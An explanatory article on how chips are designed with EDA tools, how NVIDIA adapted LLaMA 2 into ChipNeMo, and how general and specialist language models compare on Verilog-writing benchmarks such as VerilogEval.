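# General language models and specialist chip-design tools

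## How is a chip designed, and what software does the work?

Designing a chip means turning a description of what a circuit should do into geometric patterns that a factory, called a foundry, can print onto silicon. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers sketched layouts on graph paper, and technicians cut the shapes out of red film with craft knives. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor from 2026, has 320 billion transistors, far too many to draw by hand. Electronic design automation (EDA) software now does most of the translation from description to pattern. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold over 85% of the EDA market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (2026) by Kundojjala, Patel and Wong.

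A chip design starts out as text, which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write. Since about 2023, chip companies and researchers have used these models to write circuit code, help check it and operate the EDA tools. Some of the models had extra training on chip-design material, while others are general models that people also use for emails and spreadsheets. A general model could take over much more of the specialist work in some design steps than in others.

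### From specification to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages between the first plan for a chip and volume production. The design itself begins with a specification, a document of prose, tables and block diagrams that sets out what the chip must do and how fast, small and power-efficient it must be.

Engineers then turn the specification into RTL (register-transfer level) code, usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. RTL describes a circuit as registers, which are tiny memories, and the logic that moves data between them on each tick of a clock. On most large chips only 20 to 30% of the RTL is new, and companies reuse or license the rest. Before language models, software gave engineers little help with writing the new part. *Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation* (Ravindran, Patra and colleagues,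 2025) still described this work as largely manual and error-prone, while the later stages had mature tools.

One small example is a saturating adder, which adds two 8-bit numbers (each from 0 to 255) and outputs 255 whenever the true sum is larger. Image-processing circuits use these adders so that brightening a bright pixel makes it white instead of wrapping its value round to a dark one.

```verilog
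module sat_add8 (
  input  wire [7:0] a,
  input  wire [7:0] b,
  output wire [7:0] y
);
  wire [8:0] sum;
  assign sum = a + b;
  assign y   = sum[8] ? 8'd255 : sum[7:0];
endmodule
```

The first line opens and names a module, Verilog's unit of circuitry, and `endmodule` closes it. The next three lines declare two inputs and an output, each a bundle of eight wires numbered from 7 (the most significant bit) down to 0. `wire [8:0] sum;` adds an internal bundle of nine wires, because the largest possible sum, 510, needs nine bits. `assign sum = a + b;` connects those nine wires to an adder. The last `assign` sets the output to 255 if the top bit, `sum[8]`, is 1, which means the sum is at least 256. Otherwise, the output is the lower eight bits. The two `assign` lines describe pieces of hardware that exist side by side and work all the time, not instructions that run one after the other.

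The ninth wire makes the circuit correct. As Desfrene, Corradi and colleagues explain in *A mechanised, bidirectional type system for bit-width determination in SystemVerilog*, an addition takes its width from the left side of the assignment when that side is wider, so a 9-bit `sum` keeps the carry. If a designer skips `sum` and tests `a + b > 8'd255` instead, Verilog widens the two sides of the comparison only to the width of the wider one, which here is eight bits. So 200 + 100 comes out as 44, the test is never true, and the circuit compiles but never saturates. Plain `255` would work because a constant without a stated size counts as at least 32 bits, according to the documentation of VL2014, a software library for processing Verilog. People get the width rule wrong too, and Desfrene and colleagues found an error about it in an established online tutorial.

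Verification is the search for mistakes like that one. Its inputs are the RTL and the specification, and its outputs are a list of bugs and measurements of how much of the design the tests have exercised. Most of it is simulation. An engineer writes a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks the outputs, and the simulator runs it with millions of random but legal inputs. A simulator can try all 65,536 possible input pairs for the 8-bit adder, but a 64-bit adder has 2^128, which is too many for any computer to try. Random testing also misses rare cases. If the small adder failed only when both inputs were 255, 1,000 random tests would miss the bug more than 98% of the time.

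Formal verification closes that kind of gap with mathematical proof. The engineer writes an assertion, which formally states a property that must always hold. For this adder, one assertion could be that the output is never smaller than either input. A proof engine then either shows that the property holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. Proof engines run out of capacity on wide arithmetic and large designs, so engineers prove the critical properties of selected blocks and simulate the whole chip. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects. When the tests have covered enough and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL.

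Next, logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. Its other inputs are a library of ready-made logic gates for the foundry's process and a set of targets. An equivalence checker then proves that the netlist behaves the same as the RTL, which guards against bugs in the synthesis tool. Engineers repeat the check after each later step that alters the gates.

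Many netlists can implement the same RTL, and engineers choose among them by PPA (power, performance and area). Power is the electricity the circuit draws. Performance is mostly clock speed, and the slowest path between two registers limits it. If a signal takes 0.2 nanoseconds to get through that path, the clock can't tick faster than 5 billion times a second. Area is the silicon the circuit occupies, which largely determines what each chip costs. Improving one of the three often worsens another. For example, an adder that passes its carry from bit to bit needs few gates but is slow, while one that works out the carries in parallel is faster but bigger. A synthesis tool goes through thousands of such alternatives.

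Up to this point the circuit has no physical layout. Physical design creates one from the netlist and the foundry's process design kit, a package of files that describes what the factory can make. Engineers first draw a floorplan, with positions for the large blocks and a grid of power wires. Software then places millions of gates in rows (placement), builds the network that carries the clock signal to the registers, and connects everything with metal wires in ten or more layers (routing). Long wires slow signals down, so a circuit with correct logic can still miss its timing targets if its gates are poorly placed.

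The final checks, called signoff, take the finished layout and return either a pass or a list of violations. One program checks the shapes against the foundry's design rules, whose manuals can exceed 1,000 pages for advanced processes. Another extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist. Timing analysis covers every path at the fast and slow extremes of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, and power analysis looks for places where the supply voltage sags. If everything passes, the company sends the layout file to the foundry. This step is called tape-out, a name that dates from the days of magnetic tape.

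From synthesis onwards, engineers mostly control the tools with scripts, usually written in a language called Tcl. A line such as `create_clock -period 2.0 [get_ports clk]` sets the target clock period, typically in nanoseconds, and other lines load the files, start each step and save its reports. OCDCpro, a guide to open-source chip design, lists a typical script for each stage: `floorplan.tcl`, `placement.tcl`, `cts.tcl` for the clock tree, and `route.tcl`. The tool that runs these scripts, OpenROAD, can turn RTL into a finished layout in 24 hours without human intervention, according to its developers. Designers have used it for over 600 tape-outs, mostly on old manufacturing processes. Much of chip design was therefore already automated before language models were applied to it. Because the scripts are text, a language model can write them to operate tools that work internally with geometry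 and arithmetic.

### Why a late mistake costs so much

Before tape-out, engineers can fix a bug by editing the design and running the tools again. Afterwards, the company has to make the chip again, which engineers call a respin. The foundry prints each layer through a mask, a kind of stencil for light, and at the 3-nanometre generation a set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025). Wong and colleagues give figures between 8 weeks and 4 months for fabrication. Engineers can sometimes repair a fault by rewiring spare gates left on the chip for the purpose, which changes only some of the metal layers. A deeper fault usually needs a full new set of masks and another round of verification.

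Chips normally need at least one respin, in which the design is corrected and manufactured again. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. I would treat the exact figure with caution, because the sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right, and Siemens sells verification tools. The study's lead also declines to name a single cause for the fall. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told an investor conference, "It has to be A0 to production," according to SemiWiki. A0 is the first version to come back from the factory. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) connects the cost of respins with the industry's reluctance to adopt AI systems whose decisions nobody can trace.

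### Three kinds of software

Most of the programs in the flow above are EDA engines, conventional software that uses fixed algorithms written by programmers to simulate, synthesise, place, route or check a circuit. When an equivalence checker reports a match, it has proved that two versions of the design are logically equivalent.

A learned optimiser is a machine-learning system trained for one design step. NVIDIA's NVCell, for example, lays out small blocks such as logic gates, 2,500 to 3,000 of which the company must redraw for each new manufacturing process. NVCell proposes candidate layouts with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better old ones. A conventional rule checker finds violations of the design rules, and a second component fixes them one by one. This component learned by trial and error, with a reward for each fix and a small penalty for each step. NVIDIA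 says in *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* that NVCell cut ten months of work for eight engineers to one night on a single graphics processor. Another NVIDIA system, PrefixRL, designed a 64-bit adder that takes up 25% less area than the version from standard tools. Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks on a chip, is also a learned optimiser.

Language models, the third kind, are either general or domain-adapted. A general model is trained for a wide range of tasks, chip design among them. A domain-adapted model is a general model trained further on chip-design text and code, such as NVIDIA's ChipNeMo from 2023. Both work through text, writing RTL, testbenches, assertions and scripts, and reading error messages and reports. Youngman and colleagues argue that they handle geometry poorly, since it is hard to express as a sequence of words, and that their role in physical design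 has therefore remained limited to scripts and logs.

These systems differ in how narrow they are. A system is narrow if its abilities are confined to one task or field, however skilled it is and whatever its maker sells it for. NVCell equals or beats human layout engineers but can't write Verilog, so it is narrow. A general model behind a website that sells chip-design help is not narrow, even if customers use it only for chip design. ChipNeMo is harder to classify because it is a general model with further training on chip data, which does not by itself remove the model's earlier abilities.

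Some people want powerful AI kept narrow because a system that can only design circuits cannot write malware, manipulate people or pursue its own plans in the wider world. They hope society could then get much of AI's benefit without building the general systems they consider most dangerous.

### What "displacing specialist tools" could mean

The claim that general models are displacing specialist tools becomes three claims when the kinds of software are considered separately, and each could be true even if the other two are false.

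General models might replace domain-adapted models. A company that once trained its own chip-design model would then rent a general one instead. Both are language models that do the same jobs, so one can compare their results on the same tasks.

General language models might replace learned optimisers. To do so, a model would have to produce cell layouts or block arrangements as good as those from a system built only for that task, either directly or by writing a program that searches for them.

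The most radical claim by far is that general language models might replace EDA engines, so that a company would drop its simulator or timing analysis and rely on a model's answer. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their output and deciding the next step. It may launch a simulator hundreds of times in a night. This isn't evidence that models are replacing engines, because the agent takes over the work of the engineer who used to write the scripts, and the simulator gets more use than before. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which models produce the testbenches and assertions, and conventional simulation and formal tools still make the final check. If a general model wrote a whole new simulator, the vendors might lose sales, but the new program would still be an EDA engine.

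### How researchers score a model's attempts

Comparisons between language models usually rest on a score named pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard formula. Let the model make n attempts at a problem, and let c of them be correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

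where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem (n = 5) and two are correct (c = 2). A single attempt drawn at random has a 3/5 chance of being wrong, so pass@1 is 0.4. There are ten ways to draw three attempts, and only one contains all three wrong answers, so pass@3 is 0.9. The same model therefore scores 40% or 90% on the same problem, depending on k. The simpler formula 1 − 0.6³ gives 0.78, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Researchers then average the scores over all the problems in a test. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to circuit code, with 20 attempts at each problem.

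Pass@1 is the number to look at for everyday use because, as *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) points out, a coding assistant typically gives one answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula also assumes independent attempts. An agent that reads an error message and tries again violates this assumption, so its second try should not count as a second sample.

In VerilogEval, a design is "correct" if its outputs match those of a reference solution in simulation, on hand-picked and random inputs. Like any testbench, this check can miss errors on inputs it doesn't try. Youngman and colleagues cite a result in which 44.2% of generated designs that had passed their testbench failed formal equivalence checking.

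## What was ChipNeMo, and did it beat general models?

ChipNeMo was NVIDIA's attempt to make language models better at chip design by training them on the company's own files. It is still the clearest case for specialisation. In 2024 its largest version beat GPT-4, then the leading commercial model, on two of the three tasks NVIDIA tested. But much of that lead probably came from private information, because many test questions were about NVIDIA's own designs and tools, which OpenAI could not have included in GPT-4's training.

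Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) described the project in two versions of their paper, *ChipNeMo*. The 2023 version covers models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 2024 version adds a 70-billion-parameter model and the comparison with GPT-4. One practical reason for NVIDIA to train its own models was the security risk of sending unreleased designs to another company's servers.

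### How NVIDIA adapted LLaMA 2

Training a large model from scratch can take millions of hours of processor time. The team instead started from LLaMA 2, a family of general models that Meta had released for anyone to download and modify.

The team first collected data, using scripts to search NVIDIA's internal systems for RTL, netlists, testbenches, C++ programs, Tcl scripts, specifications, documentation and bug reports. It removed exact duplicates and files of extreme length, but did little other filtering because it trusted the quality of internal files. It also added some public data, including Wikipedia articles and Verilog code from GitHub.

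The team then adapted the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the words or pieces of words on a fixed list. LLaMA 2's list has 32,000 tokens, and a Verilog keyword like `endmodule` might take up two of them, `end` and `module`. The team built a second list from chip-design text and added about 9,000 of its tokens to LLaMA 2's list, choosing ones that LLaMA 2 lacked and that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model represents each token as a set of numbers, and the team started each new token with the average of the numbers for its old pieces. The longer list cut the token count of chip-design text by 1.6 to 3.3%, which saves a little computing, but it made almost no difference to accuracy.

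Most of the improvement came from the next stage, continued pretraining. This trained the model to predict the next token in chip-design text, as Meta had done with general text. It took 23,200 steps of about a million tokens each, or roughly 24 billion tokens in one pass through the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this stage used 20,500 processor-hours on NVIDIA A100s, which is less than a week with 128 running at once. Meta's original training of that model had used 1,720,320 processor-hours. Continued pretraining took 4,940 processor-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2,620 for the smallest one.

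LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, helped much less than retraining the whole model. On multiple-choice questions about chip design, LoRA raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average score from 47.1% to 49.6% at best, while full retraining raised it to 57.7%.

After continued pretraining, a model can extend a piece of text but is poor at following requests. The team therefore fine-tuned its model on example requests with good answers: 128,000 general conversations and only about 1,400 examples from chip design. Training on the chip examples more than once made the model repeat them as answers to unrelated questions. The team also tried continuing the pretraining of a LLaMA 2 model that Meta had already tuned for chat, but this damaged the model's ability to follow instructions so badly that the team called the result useless.

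The last component was retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and pasting the most relevant passages into the model's prompt. A small separate model does the search by matching questions to passages. To train it, the team picked random passages from its documents and had a language model write a question that each one answers. The team then added passages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer, so that the search model would learn the difference. After training on 3,000 such examples, the search model performed twice as well as before and 30% better than a popular alternative.

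### How the 13-billion-parameter model did

Liu and colleagues tested ChipNeMo on three jobs. One was an assistant that answers engineers' questions about designs, tests and internal software. NVIDIA's studies had found that designers spend up to 60% of their time on debugging and checklist work. Designers may also have to wait for answers from an expert in a distant time zone. For the test, designers wrote 88 questions with reference answers, and people graded the responses out of 10.

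The second job was writing short scripts for two design tools. One is an internal NVIDIA Python library, and the other is a commercial timing analyser that engineers control with Tcl. A program marked the easy and medium scripts against reference answers. Engineers graded the hard ones, which run to tens of lines, from 0 to 100%.

For the third job, the model summarised entries from NVIDIA's bug database, once for engineers and once for managers, and suggested who should deal with each bug. The test used 40 bugs with long histories, and people rated the results from 1 to 7. The bug reports were often longer than the 4,096 tokens the models could take in at a time, so the team's software split each report into chunks, had the model summarise them, and then had it summarise the summaries.

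The table gives the results from the 2023 version. The general 13-billion-parameter model had the same chat training as ChipNeMo but no chip-design data.

| Test | LLaMA 2, 13 billion | ChipNeMo, 13 billion | LLaMA 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without retrieval (out of 10) | 2.33 | 5.21 | 2.35 |
| Assistant with retrieval (out of 10) | 6.46 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| Easy Python scripts (150 tasks) | 7% | 44% | 3% |
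| Medium Python scripts (30 tasks) | 4% | 39% | 4% |
| Hard Python scripts with hints (10 tasks) | 15% | 41% | 49% |
| Hard Tcl scripts with hints (10 tasks) | 6% | 36% | 18% |
| Technical bug summary (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.61 | 4.92 |
| Bug summary for managers (out of 7) | 3.15 | 4.24 | 4.58 |
| Suggested assignment (out of 7) | 3.00 | 3.61 | 3.91 |

ChipNeMo beat the general model of its own size on every test. The larger general model, LLaMA 2 70B, scored about 0.3 points higher than ChipNeMo on each of the three bug tasks, and the two tied as assistants when both had retrieval.

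Retrieval improved the assistant's score more than chip-design training did. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 2.33 with neither. Training alone added 2.88 points, retrieval alone added 4.13, and the two together added 5.07. For a company that already had good document search, the extra training would have added 0.94 points.

ChipNeMo had even that advantage only when the search failed. When retrieval missed the right passage, ChipNeMo scored 6.36 and LLaMA 2 70B scored 5.20, presumably because ChipNeMo had learned some of the missing information in training. When retrieval found the passage, LLaMA 2 70B led by 8.38 to 7.86. Better search should therefore reduce the benefit of specialisation, and so should models that can read more text at once. The assistant in this test worked from short extracts, but many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens and can read long documents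 whole.

The scripts show a similar pattern. A general model can't guess the function names in a private Python library, so the very low scores on the easy tasks are unsurprising. For the hard tasks, engineers added explanations of the functions each script needed, and LLaMA 2 70B then overtook ChipNeMo in Python but stayed behind in Tcl. Liu and colleagues suspect it had seen little Tcl in training. If so, specialisation would have a real advantage in rare languages. But there were only ten hard tasks for each tool, so one script could shift a score by ten percentage points. The gap in Python is smaller than that, and the gap in Tcl is about two scripts.

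The 2023 argument for ChipNeMo was therefore largely about cost. Liu and colleagues cite research in which a model with 62 billion parameters cost 8 to 12 times as much to run as one with 8 billion at the same speed. ChipNeMo 13B fits on one A100 GPU, unlike LLaMA 2 70B. If a small adapted model does roughly as well as a large general one, a company with thousands of engineers can save a lot of money by using it. However, the method works best with billions of tokens of internal text, which many smaller chip companies don't have.

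The team acknowledged that none of these models came close to human experts. One of the sample answers in the 2023 version contains a mistake that an engineer could easily miss. ChipNeMo was asked for an assertion to check that signal A is true within five clock cycles of signal B being true. Its answer included `a |-> ##[1:5] b`, which means that whenever A is true, B must follow within one to five cycles. This reverses the two signals, so the code would compile and run but check the wrong property.

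### The comparison with GPT-4

For the 2024 version, the team trained LLaMA 2 70B on NVIDIA's files in the same way. This removed the general model's size advantage over ChipNeMo, and the team added GPT-4 as a stronger model for comparison.

ChipNeMo 70B beat GPT-4 as an engineering assistant, where expert graders gave it an average of 6.0 out of 7. (The scale had changed since 2023, so this score is not comparable with the 7.40 out of 10 above.) It also beat GPT-4 at writing scripts for design tools, and got more than 70% of the simple ones right. It did not beat GPT-4 at summarizing bugs, where its ratings were above 5 out of 7 and Liu and colleagues call it only "competitive".

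Bug summaries also depended least on private knowledge. A bug report contains most of what the model needs, so the model mainly has to read and condense text, which general models do well. The assistant and the scripts depended much more on NVIDIA's internal documents and function names. This fits the view that ChipNeMo outperformed GPT-4 where it had information that GPT-4 lacked.

The team's multiple-choice tests allow a more direct check because they separate private knowledge from public knowledge. After continued pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.6% to 67.9% on questions about NVIDIA's own designs, and from 55.5% to 56.8% on general circuit design questions. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 16.4 points on NVIDIA's designs and 1.6 on general circuits. As far as these questions can measure, most of what the models learned was about NVIDIA.

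An important exception is the part of the VerilogEval test with problem descriptions written by people, where the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.0% to 22.4%. These problems are public, so the gain can't come from knowing NVIDIA's proprietary information. Extra training on RTL made the model better at writing RTL, although it still failed more than three quarters of the problems.

I think ChipNeMo was useful to NVIDIA, because a chip company needs an assistant with its private knowledge. But beating GPT-4 with that knowledge doesn't show whether a specialised model is better at designing chips than a general one with the same information. A fairer test would have given GPT-4 the same extra training on the same files, and the team did not run that experiment.

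Part of ChipNeMo's score also came from a training technique that isn't specific to chips. For the 2024 version, the team switched its chat training to SteerLM, in which a second model rates the example answers for qualities such as helpfulness, and the chat model learns what high-rated answers look like. This raised the assistant's rating by 0.62 points on a 7-point scale compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The roughly 1,400 chip-design examples helped most with scripts, where they improved the rate of correct answers by 18%.

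The tests were small, and NVIDIA ran them itself. With 88 questions for the assistant and 40 bugs for the summaries, a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance. According to the 2023 version's list of contributions, the engineers who supplied the assistant's chip-specific training examples also wrote its test questions and graded the answers. Even if they graded fairly, their training examples may have resembled the test questions, which would help ChipNeMo and not the other models.

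### Did ChipNeMo lose its general abilities?

ChipNeMo kept nearly all of them. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model before and after continued pretraining, in per cent.

| Test | LLaMA 2 | ChipNeMo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 55.4 | 53.4 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 76.3 | 76.7 |
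| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 17.1 | 17.7 |

The largest loss was two points, on MMLU, and three of the six scores rose slightly. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.1 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2024 version that adaptation did not degrade general abilities, but in the body of the paper they report a slight degradation. The second description matches the scores better, but the difference is small.

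ChipNeMo wasn't narrow by the definition given earlier, because someone with access to it could also have asked it about history or had it write ordinary software. It wasn't especially good at those things by today's standards, because LLaMA 2 wasn't either.

The team had tried to preserve the model's general abilities. It mixed public text into the pretraining data partly for this reason, and general conversations outnumbered chip-design examples by about 90 to 1 in the fine-tuning. It also chose a low learning rate, so each training step changed the model only a little.

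In an experiment with a learning rate 60 times higher, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Its average on the chip-design questions also fell, from 43.4% before any adaptation to 25.5%. The only improvement was a small rise in its coding score.

The experiment suggests that answering questions about chips relies on some of the same language ability as answering questions about anything else. It also shows that training a model on chip data doesn't produce a useful narrow system by default. A narrow chip-design model may still be possible, because the team was looking for a good training setting, not trying to remove particular abilities, and a high learning rate is a crude way to make a model forget.

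### What do NVIDIA's engineers use now?

NVIDIA still presents ChipNeMo as a working tool. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, discussed it at the GTC conference in March 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, ChipNeMo explains parts of a chip to junior engineers, summarises bug reports and sends them to the right designers.

ChipNeMo has a sibling model, BugNeMo. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Dally says the training data for the two included the RTL and architecture specifications of every graphics processor NVIDIA has designed. He calls ChipNeMo "a very patient mentor". In a longer quotation in PC Gamer, he says senior designers used to spend a great deal of time on basic questions, such as how a texture unit works. Access to private documents matters a lot in answering such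 questions. Computer Weekly's account doesn't mention script writing, the other job at which ChipNeMo had beaten GPT-4.

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes both models as starting from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, which are very old by 2026 standards. Dally's remarks don't make clear whether NVIDIA has since moved them to newer base models, though it may have. He also gives no new test scores, so his remarks don't show how ChipNeMo would compare with a current general model that can search the same documents.

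NVIDIA has turned to general tools for writing software. In November 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang told a staff meeting that he wanted AI to automate every task it could and that the company's software engineers used Cursor, a code editor built around language models, according to Fortune (2025). In a March 2026 keynote speech, he said that "100% of NVIDIA" was using Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and often all three, as recorded in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both run on general models.

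I wouldn't take the 100% literally. Huang went on to speak specifically of software engineers, and NVIDIA sells the processors that these tools run on, so he has an interest in making the tools sound indispensable. But they are clearly widely used. Tom's Hardware reports that over 30,000 NVIDIA engineers have a specialised version of Cursor and that the company produces three times as much code as before. Cursor claims that the bug rate has stayed flat. It is unclear how much of this code describes circuits and how much is ordinary software.

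A company can adapt the software around a general model, connecting it to internal documents, tools and coding rules, without training a specialised model. It can then swap in a better general model when one comes out. ChipNeMo's training is tied to one base model, so NVIDIA would have to repeat it for each new one. NVIDIA can afford this, at about 1% of the original training cost, but retrieval mostly avoids the extra work.

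NVIDIA has also brought agents into chip design, as Burt reported in July 2026 in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) adds that the company uses its own Vera processors for this work. In 2023, Liu and colleagues expected domain-adapted models like ChipNeMo to power such agents.

So far, the evidence from NVIDIA's own benchmark favours general models for that role. In 2026, NVIDIA and ChipAgents, a start-up that automates chip design, released a test of how well AI agents design chips. The best agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a general model, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The agent scored only 16.6%, but ChipAgents had deliberately made the test hard.

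## Do general models now write circuit code better than specialist ones?

The best general models now write circuit code better than specialist ones, at least on small circuits. In a comparison that NVIDIA researchers published in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct Verilog in 90.8% of its attempts, while the best model with extra training on circuit code did so in 75.0%. However, the specialist models were small and still beat some of the general ones.

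In the tests below, a model reads a description and writes a circuit in one go, with no compiler or simulator to check its work. An agent that could run those tools would do better, because they catch many of the simpler errors.

### What the tests contain

VerilogEval, the most common test, has 156 problems from HDLBits, a website of Verilog exercises. The problems are similar to the saturating adder shown earlier. People wrote the descriptions for one version, VerilogEval-Human, and a language model wrote them for the easier VerilogEval-Machine. The scores below are for VerilogEval-Human unless stated otherwise.

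RTLLM has 50 designs, such as clock dividers and multi-stage pipelines. Models get no code to fill in, so they have to work out the inputs and outputs from a prose description. RTLLM checks whether each circuit works and compares its power, speed and area with those of a human engineer's version.

NVIDIA's CVDP is broader. The 2025 paper that introduced it, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, describes 783 problems in 13 categories, all written by human experts. Of these, 302 are design tasks to be solved in a single attempt. *Arch* (2026), a paper about a new hardware language, divides those 302 into 221 that require a whole design from a specification, 66 that provide part of a design to complete or edit, and 15 that mostly involve fixing or restructuring existing code. The tests run each design in several configurations, so a circuit that works in only one of them can fail.

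ChipBench, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), has 44 modules to write and 89 faulty ones to repair. Most of the 44 stand alone, six must use smaller modules supplied with the problem, and nine are parts of open-source processors. The tests combine hand-picked awkward cases with more than 1,000 random ones.

The table shows how short the circuits are. The figure for CVDP comes from *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) and the others from Yu and colleagues.

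| Test | Circuits to write | Average length of the code |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 156 | 16 lines |
| RTLLM | 50 | 46 lines |
| CVDP (single-attempt design tasks) | 302 | 43 lines |
| ChipBench | 44 | 62 lines |

### When general models took the lead

In 2023, a small amount of specialist training could greatly improve a language model's circuit code. Researchers made VeriGen by fine-tuning a language model on open-source Verilog. RTLCoder followed in December 2023. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Karri and colleagues, 2026) reports that RTLCoder beat GPT-3.5 on VerilogEval despite its small size.

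The lead then changed several times. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who built the last model in the table, reported the scores below in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*.

| Model | Date | Kind | Parameters | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder | December 2023 | Specialist | 6.7 billion | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | General | Undisclosed | 60.1% |
| CraftRTL | September 2024 | Specialist | 15 billion | 68.0% |
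| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | General | 671 billion | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | General | 671 billion | 81.5% |
| CodeV-R1 | May 2025 | Specialist | 7 billion | 69.9% |

Zhu and colleagues tested the general models themselves but took the scores for RTLCoder and CraftRTL from those models' own papers. CraftRTL and DeepSeek-V3 tied, but either could easily have scored higher if both had been tested the same way. DeepSeek-R1's lead is too large to be explained by differences in testing. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, isn't in the table, so general models may have overtaken specialist ones a few months before January 2025.

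### The 2026 comparison

*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison. It tests general, coding and RTL-specific models on the same 156 VerilogEval problems, with ten attempts at each, and records whether each wrong answer failed to compile or compiled but behaved incorrectly. The table combines some of the paper's error categories and omits a few models.

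| Model | Kind | Correct | Did not compile | Compiled but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.8% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Coding | 89.0% | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 86.3% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 81.7% | 1.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 76.9% | 7.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 76.2% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| ScaleRTL, 32 billion | RTL-specific | 75.0% | 3.0% | 22.0% |
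| CodeV-R1, 7 billion | RTL-specific | 69.7% | 3.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | General | 69.0% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 67.9% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 64.4% | 29.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | Coding | 15.4% | 61.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Coding | 11.9% | 63.9% | 24.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads ScaleRTL by nearly 16 points. Some of the NVIDIA researchers who built ScaleRTL also worked on this comparison, and they had no obvious reason to make ScaleRTL look bad. The gaps between ScaleRTL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are only two or three problems, too few to mean much.

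The specialist models are good at writing code that compiles, and most of their failures are circuits that behave incorrectly. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures are code that doesn't compile. Of its answers that compiled, 91% were correct, compared with 77% for ScaleRTL and 72% for CodeV-R1. Gemini's mistakes are much easier to find and fix because a compiler reports syntax errors immediately.

Some of those syntax errors may reflect the layout of the answers more than knowledge of Verilog. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 11.9% here but 31.9% when Zhu and colleagues tested it on VerilogEval, while CodeV-R1 scored almost the same in both studies. Scores from different studies therefore shouldn't go in one ranking, and a general model's low score may be partly due to the instructions it received.

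Every maker of a leading general model in this table has since released a newer one. The specialist models are even older. CodeV-R1 dates from May 2025, and ScaleRTL is also from 2025.

### What the best models still get wrong

Liu, Yang and colleagues describe 90.8% as a ceiling. They divide the circuits that compile but work incorrectly into two groups. In one, the model solved the same problem on another of its ten attempts, so trying again would help. In the other, it failed all ten times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first group made up 2.2% of attempts and the second 4.2%.

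Most of the second group are gaps in one model's knowledge that another model can fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 148 of the 156 problems at least once, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 146, and the 17 models together solved 150.

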